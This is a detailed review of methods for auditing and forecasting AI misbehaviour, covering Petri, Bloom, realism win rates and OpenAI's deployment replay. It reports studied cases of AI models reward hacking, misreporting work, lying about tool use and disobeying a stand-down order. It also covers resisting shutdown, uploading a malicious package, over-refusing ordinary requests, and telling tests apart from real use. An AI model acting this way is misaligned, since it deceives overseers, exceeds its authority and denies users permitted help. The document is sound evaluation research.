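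The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48%, o3 with 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37%. Pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% if they had given verdicts at random in the same proportions. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42.

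In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. Such disputes can help identify unclear wording in the specification, but they make the failure rates uncertain. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of scenarios with the most disagreement in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

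### What disagreement finds and misses

Disagreement also exposed faults in individual models. Claude 4 Opus refused to help with a study plan for synthetic biology because of a filter against biological weapons, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which didn't have the filter, answered. Some larger models refused a request for code that used "unsafe", an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller ones treated it as harmless.

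Disagreement between models isn't always a fault. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence from household items, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification isn't detailed enough to distinguish a good answer from a merely acceptable one. Its writers may reasonably prefer to leave that choice open.

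A more serious problem for safety testing is that models can agree and all be wrong. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the specification's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. Whether or not the refusal was sensible, a search for disagreement would have missed it. Similarly, if five email assistants all suppress replacement notices when the user is away, comparing them won't reveal the problem. Models from one company are especially likely to share such faults because they share much of their training.

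Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement can come from differences in training data and methods, not only from gaps in a specification. Claude models did most of the scoring, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations, so values more prominent in other companies' models may be missing.

### How often do these conflicts arise?

The 1,000 scenarios are a random sample of the question set, so 1.1% is a fair estimate of the rate for the whole set, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2%. But the set contains only questions that three models wrote about random pairs of values, so the estimate doesn't apply to the mix of questions that users ask.

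Random pairing made common values much rarer than they are in Huang and colleagues' data. There, five values, led by helpfulness and professionalism, account for nearly 24% of all appearances, while three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. If Zhang and colleagues had drawn values in proportion to their use, about 42% of the pairs would have included at least one of those five, compared with only about 0.3% when all values have equal weight.

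Weighting the pairs by those frequencies wouldn't solve the problem, because two common values may rarely conflict. Huang and colleagues found that Claude resisted or redirected what the user seemed to value in about 12% of the conversations they analysed. Those are conflicts between a user and the assistant, whereas Zhang and colleagues were looking for conflicts between principles that the assistant is supposed to follow. Someone would have to search real conversations for conflicts between principles to find out how common they are.

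Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, stay closer to ordinary use. They search for categories of question, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, instead of single prompts. A model trained on public collections of real conversations, including WildChat, proposes categories, and another writes realistic questions for each. A third model scores the tested model's answers against one of 12 principles, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour, and a filter helps the search avoid questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

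One version of the search trains the first model to propose categories that produce worse answers. The other repeatedly asks a strong model what the worst questions so far have in common, then tries variations. For the same number of questions, both found categories with worse average scores than random sampling from the natural distribution did. Some failures depended on a combination of features. For example, a question about the future of technology was much more likely to lead to a claim that AI would rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a list in sequence.

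Developers can link a category to real use, which they usually can't do with a single attack prompt. Suppose 30% of the answers in a category are unsafe, and one in 100,000 questions in a developer's logs belongs to it. Multiplying the two rates, as Yu and colleagues did with refusal rates, gives a rough estimate of three unsafe answers per million questions. This estimate leaves out failures in categories the search didn't find.

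## Petri: audits written by a model, and the cost of realism

A conflict between two values can fit into a single message, but testing an agent like the email assistant requires a situation that responds to what the agent does. Such situations take a long time to build by hand. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has a language model improvise them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software.

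### From a seed instruction to a score

A researcher begins with a seed instruction, a plain description of what to probe. For the email assistant, it might read: "Test whether the assistant hides a message announcing that another product will replace it." The audit then has three stages:

1. An auditor model plans a scenario, writes the assistant's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as one that archives mail.
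2. The model under test, called the target, starts work. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call, including the contents of the inbox. It can also return to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other qualities, including how concerning the behaviour is overall.

The seed instruction usually sets only a few factors, and the auditor chooses the rest during the audit, such as whether the user is away or approves each action. Petri therefore neither enumerates combinations systematically nor samples real use. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke each behaviour. The mix of 181 seeds in the second version is largely arbitrary.

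Researchers can still use Petri to vary one factor at a time. Anthropic did this with scenarios in which an agent finds evidence of wrongdoing in a company's files. Models were less likely to report it to outsiders when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean.

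Petri is also good at showing that a model is capable of a particular behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes audits based on four misaligned steps in a real security incident. Given only a general description of each step, the auditor got the open model GLM 5.2 to reproduce all four, though some took many more attempts than others.

### Bloom and "Pressure Reveals Character"

Bloom, a companion tool, focuses on one behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model reads a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios meant to provoke it, and plays them out with the target. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of runs that score at least 7.

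As with other suites written to provoke a behaviour, the result isn't a failure rate in ordinary use. It can also change considerably with the model that writes or plays the scenarios. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, testers can also add a small amount of structure. For example, five scenarios make 15 tests when each is run in its original form and with two variations, such as emotional pressure or a changed name.

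In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used both tools, along with scenarios they wrote by hand, to build a benchmark of 904 scenarios for 37 behaviours. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results, and the 24 models tested passed between 43% and 90% of the benchmark.

To check realism, Petrova and Burden asked people with experience of AI to rate 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters for each. They report an overall realism score of 4.10, but this average includes ratings of how clear and important the scenarios were and whether they tested the intended behaviour. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, though still respectable: 3.86 for how likely the situation was and 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt. Even when people find a scenario realistic, the model under test may still identify it as artificial.

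### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a model one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and asking it to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model mistakes the audit for real use. A model that couldn't tell them apart would average 50%.

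The team tried this on audits of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task by cheating. The target was told to fix a program with an impossible test and not to change the test. When the auditor invented everything, the win rate was 4.6%. When the team gave the auditor real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and code to work from, the rate rose to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits.

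Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15%, and doing both raised it to 19%.

Models also judge some real conversations to be tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it rated the harmful chats the least realistic. The win rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on which real transcripts the testers use and which model compares them. Models may also carry their suspicion of being tested into real use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test accidentally connected to the internet, after discounting considerable evidence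 that its surroundings were real.

### Asking the target what looks fake

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri audits harder to recognise. One of them, critique refinement, uses extra copies of the target model to improve everything the auditor does:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message from the user or the result of a tool call.
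2. A copy of the target reads the draft in context and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of every action and revised each one twice. A knockout tournament between the revised drafts then selected one.

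The other technique, DISH, is for coding agents. It runs the target inside the software real users run, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepts the traffic between that software and the model. The target receives the software's genuine instructions and tool definitions, while the auditor still controls the conversation.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on 149 of Petri's seeds and DISH on 24 coding seeds, half of which were rewordings of the others. The table gives the realism win rates as percentages.

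| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

With so few coding seeds, only the DISH improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining DISH with four rounds of refinement gave the highest win rate on the coding seeds for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

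One reason for caution is that the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and compared the finished transcripts. The auditor may partly have learned to match that model's stated idea of realism. But according to scores from two other models, critique refinement also made the Claude and Gemini targets less likely to voice suspicion during the audit. This suggests that the improvement isn't just an effect of using the same model throughout. GPT-5.5 seldom voiced suspicion to begin with, so its results are little evidence either way.

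### How much of the gap remains

All the win rates in the table are well below 50%. To test whether dramatic scenarios were the main problem, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original. Although each pair shared the same ordinary task, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them didn't reliably help. Something about the simulated surroundings still made the audits distinguishable from real sessions.

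More computing power helps if the auditor uses it to revise. With 16 rounds of critique, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 reached 34%. Writing more drafts without critique hardly helped, probably because each critique identifies a flaw to remove, while a new draft may repeat it.

The team also tried a longer audit at roughly similar cost, giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 to make several attempts at the same seed. The most concerning attempt contained more misbehaviour than the refined audits but was less realistic. A tester who mainly wants to provoke misbehaviour may therefore do better with more attempts.

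Choosing the most realistic attempt didn't close the gap either. For Sonnet 4.6, this method had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement, when the team used separate comparisons to choose the best attempt and to score it. Using the same comparisons for both inflated the win rate to 26%, which is the same selection problem that the twelve-factor experiment's designers had to guard against.

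### Realism competes with the seed instruction

Many seeds call for situations that are rare in real use, so a model looking for signs of a test will often flag what the tester wants to include. Suppose the seed for the email assistant requires a replacement notice while the user is away. A critic might suggest burying the notice in a newsletter, changing it to a routine software update, or having the user reply from a phone. Each change makes the audit more believable, but the second removes the replacement notice and the third removes the user's absence, both of which the tester asked for.

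Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models score how closely each audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered this score for all four targets. The drop was largest for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73, and modest for the other three. The realism gains persisted among audits that stayed close to their seeds, so departing from the seeds doesn't explain all the improvement.

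To find out why GPT-5.5's audits drifted so far, the team used ten seeds especially prone to drift. GPT-5.5 normally served as target, critic and selector. The team gave each role in turn to Opus 4.8, and the audits returned to their seeds only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the seed's specific aim in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to help make high-stakes actions realistic, which kept those actions closer to the original plan.

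The team wondered whether GPT-5.5 caused the drift by giving the auditor finished text to paste in. They asked it for notes instead, but this made no difference, so the cause seems to be the content of its advice rather than the form.

A tester could combine Petri with structural enumeration by turning the email assistant's 81 combinations into 81 seeds. Because of this drift, though, they couldn't assume that each audit contained the intended settings. They would have to label the finished transcripts and calculate coverage from those labels. The missing combinations would probably include many of the most suspicious ones, since those attract the most criticism.

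Anthropic had run into a related problem in January 2026, when it made Petri's seeds more realistic. The revised audits introduced opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed or ignored the opportunities.

### Why misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in one

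Critique refinement also changed what the audits found. The average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues looked closely at three models, not including Gemini, and found that the audits had changed in much the same way for all three. Users stated harmful aims less openly, and the scenarios applied less pressure and built up more slowly. For GPT-5.5, the share of audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%.

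Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests that looked like routine work. The number of transcripts with a marked case rose from 4 to 19. One seed makes the target a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the instructions made this role explicit, the user asked for MDMA, and every target refused. In the refined audit, the instructions resembled those of any online shop, and the user asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the market and ranked the sellers before identifying the request as one it should have refused. GPT-5.5 refused throughout its refined audit.

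Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work during long tasks. In one audit, it told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. Most of the ordinary audits were too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits no longer provoked drastic action. In one seed, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 found evidence of falsified readings, was ordered to stand down, and then learned that another false report was due in an hour. It disobeyed the order and alerted the regulator. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within the legal limit, nobody ordered it to stop, and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the remaining decisions to management.

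This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would behave better in a real crisis, because its refined audit never produced one. In Sonnet 4.6's refined audit from the same seed, emissions crossed the limit, no manager could be reached, and a lone operator asked for help. Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. Each target had helped to shape its own audit, so the two models faced different conditions of human oversight, and comparing their scores would partly mean comparing those conditions.

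The adherence score doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.5's concerning score fell by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and by almost exactly as much in audits that followed their seeds closely. An audit can get a high adherence score by keeping the right plant, tools and instructions, but still lack the event that would make the target act.

These results can't establish that models misbehave more when they believe a situation is real, because critique refinement changed the requests as well as their apparent realism. Sonnet 4.6 may have searched for drug sellers because it thought the customer was real, or just because nobody mentioned that the market was illegal. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain the results mostly by such changes in content. They also cite work on Gram, a similar tool for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic surroundings and fewer prompts to misbehave reduced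 measured sabotage almost to zero.

A convincing audit may still be unrepresentative. Real people send blunt harmful requests, even though Sonnet 4.6's predecessor tended to treat them as tests. A method that removes whatever looks like a test will tend to remove these requests too, and GPT-5.5 had complied with more of them than the two Claude models had. The refined audits may therefore miss a weakness in GPT-5.5 that matters after release.

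### What the auditor has in front of it

The effect of realistic material also depends on how the auditor uses it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran about 20 coding audits for each combination of auditor, target and material. The auditor was given either nothing extra, a real codebase, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The table gives the average reward-hacking score on a scale from 1 (none) to 10.

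| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 appears to cheat almost never or almost all the time, depending on the auditor and its material.

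The codebase greatly lowered the scores when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor they were already too low to fall much. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor to a less provocative scenario, or that the target may have taken the task more seriously because it was realistic. The judges rated the Grok 4.5 audits as more realistic with the codebase, but this is consistent with both explanations.

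Along with the transcripts, the team had given the auditor the benchmark's abstract, which describes the kind of cheating the benchmark measures. The abstract alone produced most of the increase in scores, so the auditor had mainly gained a better idea of what to test for, rather than learned the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts consistently affected flattery or compliance with harmful instructions.

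Slater and colleagues then repeated Kissane and colleagues' reward-hacking audits. On the ten-point scale, real codebases clearly reduced cheating in three of the four pairings of auditor and target. With Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no grader, the differences were no longer significant. Kissane and colleagues may therefore have found no significant effect of realism partly because their grader was coarse, though the two teams also used different models. The benchmark transcripts had no effect in these audits, even on the ten-point scale.

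Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before a full study. This would show how much a result depends on the auditor, but not which auditor comes closest to real use.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to leave less of the scenario to the auditor. Each audit begins with a real, harmless coding session from a public collection, and the auditor takes over partway through. From there, the auditor still decides which temptations or difficulties the target meets.

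## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation stays closer to real use than a continuation audit does. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an existing model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. By doing this hundreds of thousands of times, OpenAI can estimate how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use, then check the estimate after release.

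Williams, Raymond and Carroll published an early version of the method in December 2025 as *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a pilot of the method and claims only that the earlier research could predict whether misbehaviour would increase very significantly. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues went further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, comparing forecast rates with real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, still lists the method alongside fixed test suites, monitoring and adversarial audits.

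### Replacing one reply

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
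4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and measures the share of replies that show each one. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

The method predicts *r*(X), the rate of some misbehaviour when people use model X, from *r*(X → Y), the rate when X answers conversations that people had with model Y.

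For the email assistant, the team would take stored mailboxes, remove the old model's summaries and have the new model write its own. The fault with long threads occurs once in 200 messages, so about 1,000 of 200,000 stored messages would trigger it, enough to measure its rate well. Only about four of the messages would be replacement notices sent to absent users, so the replay would measure the fault with those notices very roughly.

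Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies and could read the model's reasoning when judging honesty.

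The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who use the models through their own software, and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, the team also dropped every conversation with an attached file. The results therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

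### More common or less common?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the difficult cases from real use that the company reports in its system cards. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one, the natural forecast is that it will also fail more often in use.

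The prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

That five-case gap comes entirely from two categories. No model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for all three releases, which the team counted as wrong each time. On violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts predicted the wrong direction of change twice. In one case, GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of them, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. In the other eight cases, the two methods did equally well. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the replay was right eight times and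 the difficult prompts nine times.

So the replay had a clear but narrow advantage in this sample. The extremism result does illustrate a general weakness of fixed suites, which is that they can't show which model is better once every model passes.

### How close the forecasts came

The replay can also predict the rate itself. The table gives nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

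| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
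| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay's best forecast was for lying about tools, which tripled almost exactly as predicted. The replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors were about ten times larger. Over 60 forecasts for three releases, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale.

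That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, and any sensible forecast would get the broad order right. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the model will behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

The team had planned a formal test against this "no change" forecast. Suppose a method predicts a rate *p*, and graders then find *K* cases in *N* real replies. The method receives a penalty of

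−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is small when the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. The team averaged the difference between the two methods' penalties over all 20 behaviours. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The team therefore reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured the replay at least as much as the actual average did.

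The test gave *p* = 0.66, so it does not support the claim that the replay does better than "no change". The replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher.

This score gives most weight to common behaviours. The replay's better forecast for extremism offset barely 1% of its loss on fabricated facts. A developer who cares more about extremism than about fabricated facts might judge the two methods differently.

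Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where behaviour changed most. It came closer than a forecast of "no change" on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and on three of the other nine. But this grouping puts the "no change" forecast at a disadvantage, because that forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold on all 11. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group. The better argument for the replay is that it can reveal a problem before release, which a "no change" forecast never can. For example, the replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often.

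### Three rounds of forecasts

The preregistration record for these tests is complicated, and Williams and colleagues set it out in full.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time of GPT-5.4's release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. People had been using the model for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome.

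After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes. A bug had made the difficult prompts look like worse predictors than they were. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made a forecast of "no change" look much worse than it was. The table shows the test results at each stage.

| Stage | Replay against "no change" | Replay against difficult prompts |
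|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine categories there are only 512 ways to reverse the signs, and 24 of them gave a result at least as favourable to the replay as the observed one. Williams and colleagues rightly say that this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after inspecting the outcome. Both corrections counted against their own method, which is a reason to trust their account but doesn't strengthen the evidence for the replay.

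The difficult prompts gave failure rates only for difficult prompts, so the team had to convert them into real rates. For each category, it fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models. A forecast based on only three points is unreliable. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

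The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had carried out a search. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of three.

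A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 replay people's real conversations with GPT-5.4. These conversations match real use, so any remaining error must come from the replay's environment or from chance. Comparing the results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of the change in conversations.

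The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem it has since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but this can only be checked against later releases.

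The replayed conversations were also fairly old. Those with GPT-5.2 ended on 31 January, 40 days before the team began measuring GPT-5.4's behaviour in use. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, but changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

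Another limitation of replacing one reply is that the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. If a new model tended to encourage a lonely user's dependence a little more with every message, the replay would pick up only the last step. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The 2.5-fold limit also includes this effect, so the effect can't have been very large for GPT-5.4.

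The pilot in the system card illustrates how hard it is to predict a rate even roughly. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected fewer in use because other safeguards would catch some. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000.

### Failures nobody had named

Replayed mail would include the long threads missing from all 81 email scenarios, but the audit in the third step would still be needed to identify the failures.

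Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. They report that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's replay would have found it before release. The old conversations contained no examples, but the audit still found the behaviour because the new model produced it in its own replies. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew about when it ran the audit.

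For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of 700,000 real replies found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in that sample on average, and would have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds lowers the overall confidence to 95%. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that appears ten times or more, and calculator hacking is the only evidence on whether it does.

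Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes another way to find such failures, through users' reactions. Language models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's specification. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows without checking that the user wanted this. The mistake came to light when the user ran the macro and complained that all their data had gone.

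A replay can't use such reactions, because it stops at the new model's reply. A grader who reads only the macro might well pass it. Sheahan's method finds this kind of harm, but only after it has happened to someone.

When Sheahan tested different models as judges, GPT-5 detected real problems more reliably than o3, and o3 more reliably than o1, which was about a year old at the time. A better judge may therefore find new failures in an old sample of conversations.

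### Do the replays look like tests?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning in each transcript for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how someone might oversee or grade its work.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
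|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The replays are far closer to real use than the ordinary tests are, which is an advantage over most of the methods in earlier sections. This realism is nearly guaranteed, because everything in a replayed transcript except the last reply comes from a real conversation. The ordinary tests are easy to spot because they include competition mathematics and requests to produce a file called "solution.py", and GPT-5.2 relied largely on such obvious signs to recognise tests. It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

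These percentages aren't comparable with the realism win rates for Petri audits, because seeing two transcripts side by side can expose smaller differences than judging one at a time.

The replays look slightly less like tests than real use does. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggests that this is because a model may start to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay. If so, the difference is another sign that the replay's environment has too few of the irregularities found in real use.

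A test's realism matters most if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests for agents and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

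This suggests that a test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is, and that the model's guess about the test's purpose may matter more than its awareness of being tested. Replayed conversations also have an advantage here, because nobody designed them as tests.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's next reply requires little more than the conversation so far, but a coding agent may call hundreds of tools before it replies, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

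OpenAI therefore has another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, unreleased at the time, redid the last part of each session. To make the responses realistic, the simulating model had access to:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same call;
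- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results;
- network services that it could read but not change.

A model then saw the real and simulated endings and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

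One reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results. The team also revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to improve its score against this judge, while making the judge stronger. A different model might still detect the simulation. The judge also compared two versions of only the last part of each session, and the history before it was genuine. When Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the first message of real coding sessions and simulated the rest, models identified the simulation much more often, though that study used different judges and a different method.

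A more useful check is whether simulated tools change how often a model misbehaves. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were similar to those in real use, although OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare these forecasts with rates from GPT-5.5's later use, so it is still unclear how well the method predicts a new agent's behaviour.

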